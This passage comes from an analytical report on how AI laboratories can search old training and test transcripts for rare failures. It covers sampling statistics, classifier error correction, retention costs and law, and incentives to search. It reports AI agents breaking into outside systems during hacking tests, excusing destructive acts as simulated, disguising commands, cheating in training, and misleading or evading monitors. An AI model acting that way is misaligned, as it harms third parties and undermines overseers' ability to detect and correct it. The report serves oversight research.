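| 0.025% | 25 | 25 cases would imply a rate between 0.016% and 0.037% |
| 7 in 481 million | 0.0015 | No cases, which shows only that the rate is below 0.003% |

People often misjudge whether a sample is large enough to measure rare events. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) warn lawyers about a popular sample size of roughly 2,400 documents, which supposedly gives a 2% margin of error. The margin is two percentage points of the whole collection, so for something found in 2% of documents, the margin is as large as the estimate. They imagine asking 2,400 Canadians whether they had been diagnosed with cancer that day. Probably nobody would say yes, and the survey would show only that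 fewer than 57,000 Canadians had been diagnosed.

Transcripts of the same task also tend to resemble each other. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise. If a training task rewards cheating, a model may cheat in the same way on many attempts. A sample of 10,000 attempts is therefore much less informative if it covers ten tasks than if it covers 5,000.

Rare behaviour can still be common enough to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly. Clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time,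 and a larger sample would not settle such disagreements.

### Reading more of the riskier transcripts

In stratified sampling, a laboratory divides its corpus into groups by risk and samples each group separately. It then weights the rate in each group (p) by that group's share of the corpus (w):

prevalence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Anthropic used a method of this kind to estimate that about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes contained reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused as simulated. It graded a sample of episodes from families of tasks and weighted the results by the total number of episodes in related families. In certain computer and website tasks, the rate was 0.65% early in that model's training and 0.14% late in it. Late in other models' training, it ranged from 0.022% for Claude Mythos 5.1 to 0.21% for Claude Opus 5.

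Grouping episodes by risk can reduce the number that must be read, as an invented example with a similar overall prevalence shows. Suppose that risky tasks make up 4% of training episodes, and that the failure occurs in 0.6% of those episodes and 0.001% of the rest, for an overall prevalence of 0.025%. A random sample of 20,000 episodes would contain about five cases, and its estimate would typically be off by 0.011 percentage points, nearly half the true figure. Sampling 10,000 episodes from each group instead would reduce the typical error to 0.004 points. A simple random sample would need about 133,000 episodes to match that.

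The 10,000 episodes sampled from the group that looks safe would probably contain no cases, but that result would still be consistent with a rate of up to 0.03%. Because this group makes up 96% of the corpus, the laboratory could not rule out a total number of cases more than twice its estimate.

Risk-weighted sampling applies the same idea to individual items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the daily sample. Each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a post with a one in 10,000 chance counts a thousand times as much as one with a one in ten chance. For three kinds of violation, the risk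 scores multiplied the share of true cases in the sample by 6 to 11.

The scores only determine which posts a separate language model reads and judges. Every post has some chance of being selected, so bad scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in a simulation, the 95% range became 63% wider, while the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the scores also reduced precision. Raising them to the fourth power made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few unlikely selections dominated the estimate.

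A laboratory could use scores from its existing monitors in this way. Anthropic's offline monitor was badly wrong about the Mythos 5 incident, but an inaccurate score matters less in a sample than in a filter, as long as low-scoring transcripts still have a reasonable chance of being selected.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

When a classifier labels the sample, its flags include some clean transcripts and leave out some true cases. If p is the share of transcripts it flags, r is its recall and f is its false-alarm rate, then:

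p = r × prevalence + f × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives:

prevalence = (p − f) ÷ (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works well for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, reports a flag rate of 26.1%. The classifier's recall was 82.5% and its false-alarm rate was 5.8%, so the corrected prevalence is 20.3 ÷ 76.7, or 26.5%.

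Suppose that the true prevalence is 0.025%, and that the classifier matches METR's best monitor for reward hacking, with a recall of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would flag 5.02% of transcripts, nearly all of them wrongly. If the laboratory had measured the false-alarm rate as 4.9%, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.15%, about six times the true figure. If it had measured 5.1%, the formula would give a negative number. With METR's 1,014 checked clean runs, a laboratory could measure a 5% false-alarm rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points. To estimate the prevalence to within half its true value, it would need reliable labels for about 17 million clean transcripts.

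Better classifiers have the same problem when true cases are rarer. Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of items are true cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half the flags false. A classifier that wrongly flagged one clean episode in 4,000 could produce Anthropic's figure of 0.025% even if there were no true cases. This probably didn't happen, because Anthropic's researchers read flagged outputs, but they couldn't check all of them.

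Having people check the flags avoids the need to know the false-alarm rate. The estimate is then:

prevalence = p × precision ÷ r

Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of a million sampled transcripts, people confirm 200 of them, and recall is 80%. The sample then contains about 250 cases, or 0.025%. Checking the flags at ten minutes each costs about $17,000.

This still depends on the classifier's recall, and no correction can help if recall is zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. A language model also judged the conversations, and in a set of 220 it noted suspected bugs in 125. But the developers had not connected its scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only when the agent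 crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

Anthropic's greater confidence in comparisons than in absolute rates is justified only if the classifier makes similar errors on both sides of a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge other models' answers to exam questions. For one judge, r − f in biology was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Using the same correction for both models could produce a confident but wrong conclusion about which model did better. A comparison involving Mythos 5 might have this problem, because its talk of simulations misled a monitor in a way that another model's reasoning might not.

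The correction is also hard to reuse for a new failure. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that estimates how many records fit a plain-language description, usually in under four seconds. The system scores at most 1,000 records with a fast classifier, then uses a slower language model's past verdicts to convert the scores into probabilities. Its 90% ranges contained the slower model's count 92% of the time, but its estimates were about 15% too high in total. The conversion was nearly right on average across many descriptions but still wrong for individual ones. A laboratory could use a tool like this to check whether its description of a failure is far too broad before paying for a full search.

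### Sampling what the filter discarded

Lawyers use an elusion test to check for missed documents. In a lawsuit, each side may have to find the relevant documents in a collection too large to read, so it uses keywords or software to discard most of the collection. For the test, people read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. Sidley, a law firm, describes a US patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan in which an agreed order required one party to run this test on its emails.

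If a laboratory reads a sample of n discarded transcripts and finds no cases, it can be 95% confident that the rate among all the discarded transcripts is below about 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, a sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of containing no cases. Finding none in 3,000 transcripts would put the upper limit at about 0.1%. Anthropic's first check discarded roughly 472 million transcripts, so there could still be up to about 472,000 cases among them.

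Having people check even 3,000 discarded transcripts would cost $750,000, more than the estimated $613,000 for the entire staged search. Discarded transcripts have no flagged passages, so a person would have to read each one in full, which would cost $250. Claude Fable 5.2 could read each one for about 40 cents.

| Discarded transcripts read, with no cases found | Cases that could remain among 472 million | Cost of reading with Fable 5.2 |
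|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 472,000 | $1,200 |
| 100,000 | 14,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 million | 1,400 | $400,000 |
| 122 million | Fewer than 10 | $49 million |

The table assumes that the model recognises every case it reads. If it recognised only 80% of them, the numbers in the middle column would be about a quarter higher. The test is still useful for finding large errors. If a filter had wrongly discarded 1% of all transcripts, each containing the failure, 3,000 readings would almost certainly reveal the problem.

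A low rate among the discarded transcripts is not evidence of high recall. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant. A search that discarded every document would have a miss rate of only 1%, although it had found nothing. For rare cases, the relationship is approximately:

rate among discarded transcripts = prevalence × (1 − recall)

Dimm calculates in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that measuring recall to within five percentage points requires a sample with about 400 true cases. To find that many, a laboratory would have to read 400 ÷ prevalence transcripts. That is 16,000 transcripts for a behaviour found in 2.5% of runs and 1.6 million for one found in 0.025%. For the known break-ins, it is about 27 billion, or 57 times as many as Anthropic searched.

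Under a test that requires less review, a search passes only if a sample of the discarded files contains no cases. But Dimm shows that a search needs about 94% recall to be more likely to pass than fail. He suggests sampling in stages instead. To check for recall of around 75%, the laboratory would take a random sample containing 25 true cases and pass the search if its results included at least 24 of them. It would fail the search at 14 or fewer, and otherwise enlarge the sample.

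Reviewers who know that they are reading discarded files may expect to find nothing. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend mixing 400 documents that the search identified as relevant, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software discarded. An expert then reads them without knowing which group each came from. For a laboratory, this would also show how often its reviewers dismiss correct flags, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with faulty training environments.

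### What four known incidents can show about recall

If the four known incidents were a random draw from all the serious incidents in the corpus, a search with recall R would find all four with probability R⁴, which is about 5% when R is 47%. Finding all four therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that recall was above about 47%.

Four of the seven runs were similar attacks on the same company, so a search that found one would probably find the others. Counting the seven separately would raise the bound to 65%, but that would treat them as independent. To show that recall is above 90%, a search has to find 29 out of 29 independent cases, and for 95% it has to find 59 out of 59. A poor result on only a few cases also leaves recall uncertain. The quality gate that Zhang and colleagues studied caught two of nine recurring problems in another batch, which is consistent with a recall of 6%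 to 55%.

Anthropic found all four incidents by searching runs that had, or might have had, internet access, so they were not a random sample. Even the 47% bound therefore applies only to incidents in such runs.

A laboratory can get more test cases by planting them. It could make 29 variants of known incidents with different targets, tools and wording, add them to the corpus and see whether the search finds them all. The result would measure recall only for variations the staff had thought of.

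### Choosing between a sample and a search

A random sample suits a decision that depends on a rate, such as whether a form of cheating is common enough to justify rebuilding a set of training tasks. The sample should be large enough to contain about 100 cases. At 40 cents per transcript, a sample of that size costs $1,600 if the behaviour occurs in 2.5% of runs and $160,000 if it occurs in 0.025%.

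If that is too expensive, and the laboratory has some idea where the behaviour is concentrated, it should use a risk-weighted sample. A substantial part of the sample should still come from transcripts that look safe. In the invented training example, the best sample took about half its transcripts from each group, even though the risky group made up only 4% of the corpus.

When a single missed case could leave someone harmed and unaware of it, the laboratory should search every transcript in the riskiest group. Anthropic tried to do this in July but drew the group too narrowly. Reading a few transcripts from every environment outside the group can help catch this mistake, because the fault that makes an incident possible is often much more common than the incident. For example, an open internet connection might leave traces in many runs even if only one of them ends in a break-in. If a laboratory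 had 1,000 such environments, reading ten transcripts from each would cost about $4,000. That sample would very probably reveal a connection that left traces in 30% of an environment's transcripts, and the laboratory could then search every run from that environment.

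## Which records should be kept, and for how long?

A laboratory should keep the text of its own training and test runs for several years, along with the environment settings and model versions used. Storing the text of 481 million transcripts would cost about $21,500 a year, while having a small model read it once would cost about $1.27 million. Contracts, privacy law and the risk of a leak limit how long laboratories can keep customers' records, and they delete many of them within 30 days.

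### How old the useful records were

Anthropic found the January 2026 break-in in August. If it had deleted its test transcripts after six months, it would have lost the transcript of the break-in in July. A 30-day limit would have erased that transcript by early March, and the record of the April incident before Anthropic found that incident in late July.

A shorter retention period can be enough if the laboratory stops all deletion as soon as a trigger occurs. But a laboratory that deleted transcripts after six months, and stopped doing so on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, would have saved the January transcript only if the run took place after about 21 January.

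Investigating a failure's cause may require older records than discovering the failure did. To trace the source of biased reasoning, Anthropic examined training data going back to the Claude 4 series, first released in May 2025. The known delays in discovering failures probably understate how long records stay useful, because nobody can find a failure in a transcript that has been deleted.

### Storing text costs far less than reading it

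The example corpus contains about 96 terabytes of text. The table uses the rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* and the discounted reading costs calculated earlier.

| | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Archive storage in one region, per year | $1,300 |
| Standard storage in one region, per year | $21,500 |
| Standard storage across several regions, per year | $28,000 |
| One reading with Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1.27 million |
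| One reading with Claude Fable 5.2 | $101 million |

Reading the corpus once with the small model costs as much as keeping it in standard storage for 59 years. A laboratory that produced a corpus of this size every year and kept five years' worth would pay about $108,000 a year for storage.

Google Cloud's archive storage has a low storage rate, but Google charges 5 cents for every 1,000 files written or read. For 481 million separate files, that comes to $24,000 to write them and another $24,000 to read them back, plus about $4,500 in retrieval fees. A laboratory that searched the files even once in the first year would have paid less for standard storage.

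Packing 1,000 transcripts into each file reduces the two $24,000 charges to $24 each, but deleting one transcript then requires rewriting the whole file. That is a minor nuisance for training runs but a serious one for customers' chats, which people can ask a company to delete at any time.

### What raises the bill

Images take up much more space than text. Suppose an agent operating software on a screen saves 100 screenshots of 500 kilobytes each. The images would take up 50 megabytes, about 250 times as much as the text of an average transcript. If 5% of the runs in the corpus did this, storing the images would cost about $270,000 a year.

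Keeping a full copy of the agent's computer from every run would cost far more, about $1.1 billion a year in standard storage for 481 million copies of 10 gigabytes each. A cheaper approach is to keep one copy of each starting environment and replay the agent's commands when somebody needs to see a later state. For 10,000 environments, this would cost about $22,000 a year. Replaying won't always reproduce the original result, particularly if the agent used a website that has since changed.

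Paying people to manage access and security probably costs more than storing the text. One engineer working 250 days a year at the $1,500 a day assumed earlier would cost $375,000 a year. Even internal records need this protection, because the incident transcripts may contain stolen credentials and personal data from the systems that Claude entered. A laboratory could remove such details from the copy that most staff search and keep the original, which investigators may need to identify the victims, under stricter control.

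### What a later search needs besides the transcript

The most useful addition is an inventory of every test and training environment, with its settings on the day of each run. An inventory of only the intended settings would have contained the same error Anthropic made in July, listing the connected environments as offline. A better inventory would also record whether an outside address responded to an automatic check made from inside the environment at the start of each run.

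Network logs list the machines that the agent's computer contacted, even if the agent disguised its commands in the transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did. The logs have to identify the run, or nobody will be able to match them to a transcript later. For the same reason, helper agents' logs should identify the main agent that gave them work.

The model's reasoning should be kept in full, in a separate field from its actions. The reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor on one incident and was the monitor's only clue to another. A laboratory that stores only a summary of the reasoning, or mixes it with the rest of the transcript, can't easily run a classifier both with and without it.

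Finally, the laboratory needs the exact version of the model so that it can rerun and question it. Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts after editing the evidence they saw. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions after edits that made the simulation less plausible, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also questioned the models about their actions, and Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

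All of these experiments require the model as well as the transcript. The early Opus 4.6 was a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, and a laboratory might easily delete checkpoints after releasing the final model. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs only about $450 a year to store, although the laboratory also has to protect it from theft. The laboratory doesn't need to store the model's internal activity, because researchers can recreate it by feeding the old transcript to the old model.

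### When an index pays for itself

An index is anything a laboratory prepares in advance to make later searches cheaper, such as a summary of each transcript, a set of embeddings or the scores from old classifiers. It pays for itself when:

n > (I + t × M) ÷ (F − G)

- **n** is the number of future searches that can use the index.
- **I** is the cost of building it.
- **t** is the number of years the laboratory keeps it, and **M** is the cost of storing it for a year.
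- **F** is the cost of a search without the index, and **G** is the cost with it.

Suppose Haiku 5.5 reads the whole corpus and writes a 500-token summary of each transcript. This costs $1.27 million, and storing the summaries costs about $200 a year. In a later search, the model could read all the summaries for about $12,000 and then the most promising 2% of transcripts in full for about $25,000. The model's answers add a little more, so G is roughly $40,000. Reading everything again would cost $1.27 million, so the index pays for itself by the second search.

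That calculation holds only if prices stay the same. If reading became ten times cheaper, as it did for Anthropic's small model between October and November 2026, each search would save only about $123,000, and the laboratory would need 11 searches to recover the cost. So it may be better to keep the text and wait.

If a model is already reading the transcripts for a routine check or another search, having it also write summaries would add only about $60,000. At current prices, that is worth paying if there is at least a 5% chance that one future search would use the summaries. If prices fell tenfold, the chance would have to be about 50%.

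Embeddings cost more to store than summaries. Amazon charges $0.20 per gigabyte to upload them and $0.06 per gigabyte a month to store them, according to AWS's price list, *Amazon S3*. One embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, for every 1,000 tokens of the corpus would cost about $55,000 to upload and $198,000 a year to store, nine times as much as storing the text itself. Each query would cost only about 11 cents. A laboratory that made one embedding of each summary instead would pay about $4,000 a year, but a single odd act in a long run would be harder to find.

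Old classifier scores take up so little space that storing several for every transcript would cost a few dollars a year. The scores can guide a risk-weighted sample, as in Pinterest's method, even if the classifiers were built to detect something other than the new failure. The laboratory also has to record which classifier version produced each score, because scores from different versions may not be comparable.

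An index saves little when a failure leaves text with a fixed form, such as an internet address, because a simple text check already costs under $100. It also can't replace the transcripts, because it contains only what seemed important when the laboratory made it. A summary of an agent's actions from early 2026 would probably have left out the model's reasoning for getting around a rule, because Anthropic had not yet started tracking biased reasoning closely.

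### What providers keep of customers' work

Limits on how long customer data can be kept are much stricter than any a laboratory needs to apply to its own tests. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for business customers who connect their software directly to Claude. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the terms for consumers, and OpenAI's documentation gives its terms for developers.

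| Record | Usual retention |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, developers' requests and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, consumer chats that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Anthropic, content flagged as breaking its rules | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, safety scores for flagged content | Up to 7 years |
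| OpenAI, developers' abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, saved data from its agents service | Until deleted |

The exception for flagged content preserves only the transcripts that existing classifiers recognised as a problem. A new kind of misbehaviour in a customer's run would usually not be flagged, so the transcript would be deleted with the rest. For flagged content, Anthropic can keep the scores up to five years longer than the text, and once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the flag was right.

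Anthropic keeps consumer chats longer, but it keeps them for five years only if the user allows it to train on them. People who allow this may use Claude differently from people who refuse, so a search of their chats could find cases of a failure but might give a misleading estimate of how common it is.

Both companies allow themselves to keep records longer in some circumstances. OpenAI can do so when reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. A credible report of agents breaking into outside systems might meet that test, but OpenAI could keep only the records it had not yet deleted.

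### Zero-retention contracts and records that customers hold

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none of their requests or answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made an exception for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and future models of similar ability, requiring that these records be kept for 30 days even for those customers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic's staff can't normally read the retained records. If a classifier flags something, a few approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter shows each time they do.

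Anthropic's retention rule caused it commercial problems. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the rule with OpenAI's decision in August to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. Anthropic soon changed its policy after customers pushed back, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

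OpenAI and Anthropic now have systems that search records in storage that the customer controls and pays for. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related requests, after which OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's version entered public beta in November. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), it creates a case file, without prompts or responses, for the customer's security team.

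Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily return to zero retention for the Fable models during the change. Transcripts of those customers' runs from this period may therefore be unavailable for later failure searches.

Customer-held records could make retrospective review easier, because a company may be more willing to keep its own data for years than to let a laboratory keep it. But The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's customers apply their own retention policies. One might keep records for a month and another for five years, so a laboratory wouldn't know how much of its models' work a search had covered unless customers told it. Laboratory staff also couldn't read a flagged transcript to see whether the classifier was right, so the customer would have to check it or agree to share it.

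A random sample could fill part of this gap because, unlike flagged records, it can include failures that no existing classifier recognises. OpenAI may keep a sample of requests for automated review, in addition to flagged content, under one of its private arrangements.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep identifiable personal data no longer than their purpose requires, but sets no fixed number of days. It also often gives people a right to demand deletion. "We may discover a new failure one day" is a vague purpose. A laboratory could more easily justify keeping records if it had a defined safety programme, a time limit and a reason for each kind of record. Summaries and embeddings can contain personal data too, so deleting a chat may also require deleting its entries in the index.

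The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems. Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control, and data-protection law can override them.

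These duties have not yet taken effect because an amending law postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates that law to July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028.

Even then, the rules will do little to help the searches described here. They apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring or credit decisions, so a hacking test inside a laboratory would normally fall outside them. The logs record events and need not include everything a model wrote.

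### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A US lawsuit shows that a court can override a company's deletion policy. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and on 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025), the order included supposedly temporary chats and developers' data that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days.

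OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused within days. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, an account by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the court thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. At a hearing on 27 May, the court clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. Customers with zero-retention contracts were unaffected because OpenAI had no records of their work to preserve.

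The two sides later agreed to end the duty, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs from 26 September 2025 onwards, though Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* notes exceptions. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company still holds limited data from April to September 2025. OpenAI no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

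OpenAI stores the data it kept under the order separately, gives access only to a small legal and security team, and says nobody may use it except to meet legal obligations. The order therefore exposed users to the risks of long retention without letting OpenAI use the data for safety research, such as searching for old failures.

### Weighing hindsight against exposure

Laboratories have strong reason to keep records of their own runs for a long time. If an important finding is worth $15 million to the laboratory, as in the earlier invented example, another year of standard storage for the text pays for itself by raising the chance of one by 0.14 percentage points. Old records can also help the laboratory, for example by showing that an incident was isolated. Five years seems a reasonable starting point. A model's behavior matters less once nobody uses the model, but the owner of a system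 it broke into would still want to know about the break-in.

The same records can become evidence against the company, which may discourage it from keeping or looking at them. Deleting them doesn't remove that risk entirely, because outsiders may have their own logs of a break-in, and the company would then have no records to check their account against.

For customers' records, the cost of exposure can easily exceed the cost of storage. If the archive had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, and a leak would do $1 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, almost 50 times the cost of standard storage. Deleting records after a short period by default, with a power to suspend deletion after a trigger, is easier to defend than keeping everything. The laboratory could also ask some customers to let it keep a random sample of their agents' transcripts for longer,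 with names and passwords removed. Keeping one transcript in 1,000 would leave far less to steal and still let the laboratory estimate how common a newly discovered failure had been.

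## Why does review wait for a trigger?

Laboratories mostly search old transcripts after something has gone wrong, probably because the consequences of finding an incident can cost far more than the search. When outsiders are unlikely to discover the incident, a laboratory can save money by not looking, even if the search is free. The public record doesn't show that any laboratory reasoned this way, and some delays have simpler explanations.

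### What Anthropic checked before July 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It also kept expanding its monitoring of the agents its staff use. Anthropic later said that this work had left out evaluations, especially those run with outside companies. It still generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts for evaluations.

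Anthropic had been running hacking tests for about 17 months, since February 2025, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a full search of the transcripts. The search found three incidents in about a day. In its July report, Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Reading all 141,006 transcripts would have cost about $7,000 on the assumptions used earlier, so cost can't explain the delay.

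Anthropic's other large reviews also followed a discovery, though not always another company's. It began building tools to detect cheating in training after noticing, only late in training Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the model tended to cheat. In April 2026 it found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. While tracing the fault, it found other problems, and it froze its training environments for about a month. The search of 481 million transcripts began after the fourth break-in was found by chance.

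No one outside Anthropic had reported the break-ins. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked*, neither Anthropic nor the targeted companies detected the first three until late July. PyPI's security systems had removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic still had to tell PyPI's staff what had happened.

In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. A victim can therefore notice and publicise an intrusion without anyone connecting it to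 a laboratory.

### A simple model of the decision

A company that considers only its own interests will search if:

q × r × (s × E + H − D) > c

- **q** is the chance that the transcripts contain a serious case.
- **r** is the chance that the search finds it.
- **s** is the chance that outsiders would otherwise expose it.
- **E** is what exposure by outsiders would cost the company.
- **H** is the harm the company itself bears if the case stays unfound, such as a fault that keeps spoiling its tests.
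- **D** is what finding the case costs the company, including repairs, pauses and disclosure.
- **c** is the cost of the search.

The formula assumes that the company acts on what it finds and tells the people affected. E includes most of the repairs this requires, because the company would also have to make them after an exposure.

Suppose E is $200 million, H is $1 million and D is $20 million. If s is 5%, finding a case saves the company $10 million in expected exposure costs and $1 million in harm, but costs it $20 million. That leaves it $9 million worse off, so even a free search isn't worthwhile. If s is 40%, finding a case leaves the company $61 million better off. With q at 20% and r at 80%, the search is then worth about $9.8 million, so a company would pay $1 million for it.

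At those values of q and r, a $1 million search pays off if s is above 12.6%. Making the search free would lower that threshold only to 9.5%. Cheaper classifiers therefore give a company little extra reason to search if it expects its incidents to stay hidden.

A trigger can change several of these quantities at once. After OpenAI's disclosure, other laboratories had more reason to suspect that their own agents had reached the internet, and a better idea of what to look for. They could also expect victims, journalists and shared contractors to start checking. The table combines these changes, again using invented figures.

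| | q | r | s | Value of the search before paying for it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the trigger | 2% | 40% | 5% | −$72,000 |
| Exposure becomes likelier, nothing else changes | 2% | 40% | 40% | $488,000 |
| The failure becomes likelier and easier to find, but exposure doesn't | 20% | 80% | 5% | −$1.4 million |
| All three change | 20% | 80% | 40% | $9.8 million |

A $1 million search would be worth the money only in the last row. In the third row, better information makes the search less attractive because the company is more likely to find something it would rather not know about.

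The trigger may also change E and D. A company that ignored a public warning would probably look worse if someone later exposed the problem. The second company to admit a problem may attract less blame than the first.

### What it costs to find something

Interrupted work is probably the largest cost of finding an incident. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations a day before it confirmed any incident. A laboratory can therefore incur part of D even if the alarm proves false, and the formula leaves out this possibility.

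Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments were still paused, pending either a manual review or a better monitor. If a three-week pause delays work worth $1 million a day, it costs $21 million, about the value of D in the example. The true figure could be much lower, because the chips can do other work during the pause.

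OpenAI lost the use of the research prototype involved in the attack. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model until its security was stronger, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

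The laboratory then has to deal with outsiders. Anthropic had to find contacts at the affected organisations, explain what its models had done and help with repairs. It required every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed. It also agreed to let METR's investigators read transcripts and talk to employees.

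Such investigations can take longer than planned. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice, first to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and then to work with a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI staff had to collect the data and answer questions while their own investigation was under way. The company could remove non-public information from the published findings, which limited one risk of letting investigators in.

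A finding can also change how dangerous a company's models appear. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models and attributed the increase to the recent incident disclosures. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but raised it to allow for uncertainty.

Companies that disclosed nothing can still face political consequences. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans amid alarm about the incidents. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

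The April freeze shows how much work a thorough check can create even when nobody outside the company is involved. Anthropic had to repair the flagged environments, which made up more than 10% of its training mix, rebuild its review process, and make every repaired environment pass a new check before another training run could use it. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

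Some of these costs shouldn't count against searching, because Anthropic expected the repairs to improve its models, and that benefit belongs in H. D makes a search unattractive only when it exceeds the sum of H and the expected cost of exposure.

### Liability, disclosure and the incentive not to know

Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually as it applies to makers of risky products. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compares the main rules for who pays for an accident. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. It owes the same amount whether or not it knew about the risk, so it has good reason to learn about a risk whenever the information is worth its cost.

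Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took too little care, so its incentive to look for dangers depends on how courts judge care. If a court considers only what the company knew, learning about a danger creates a duty to act on it, and the company may prefer not to know. If the court also asks whether a reasonable company would have investigated, ignorance protects it much less.

The argument for strict liability depends on victims discovering the harm and identifying who caused it. An organisation that never notices an intrusion can't sue over it. Suppose an intrusion does $5 million of damage and the victim has a 5% chance of tracing it to the laboratory. Even if the laboratory would certainly lose in court, it expects to pay only $250,000.

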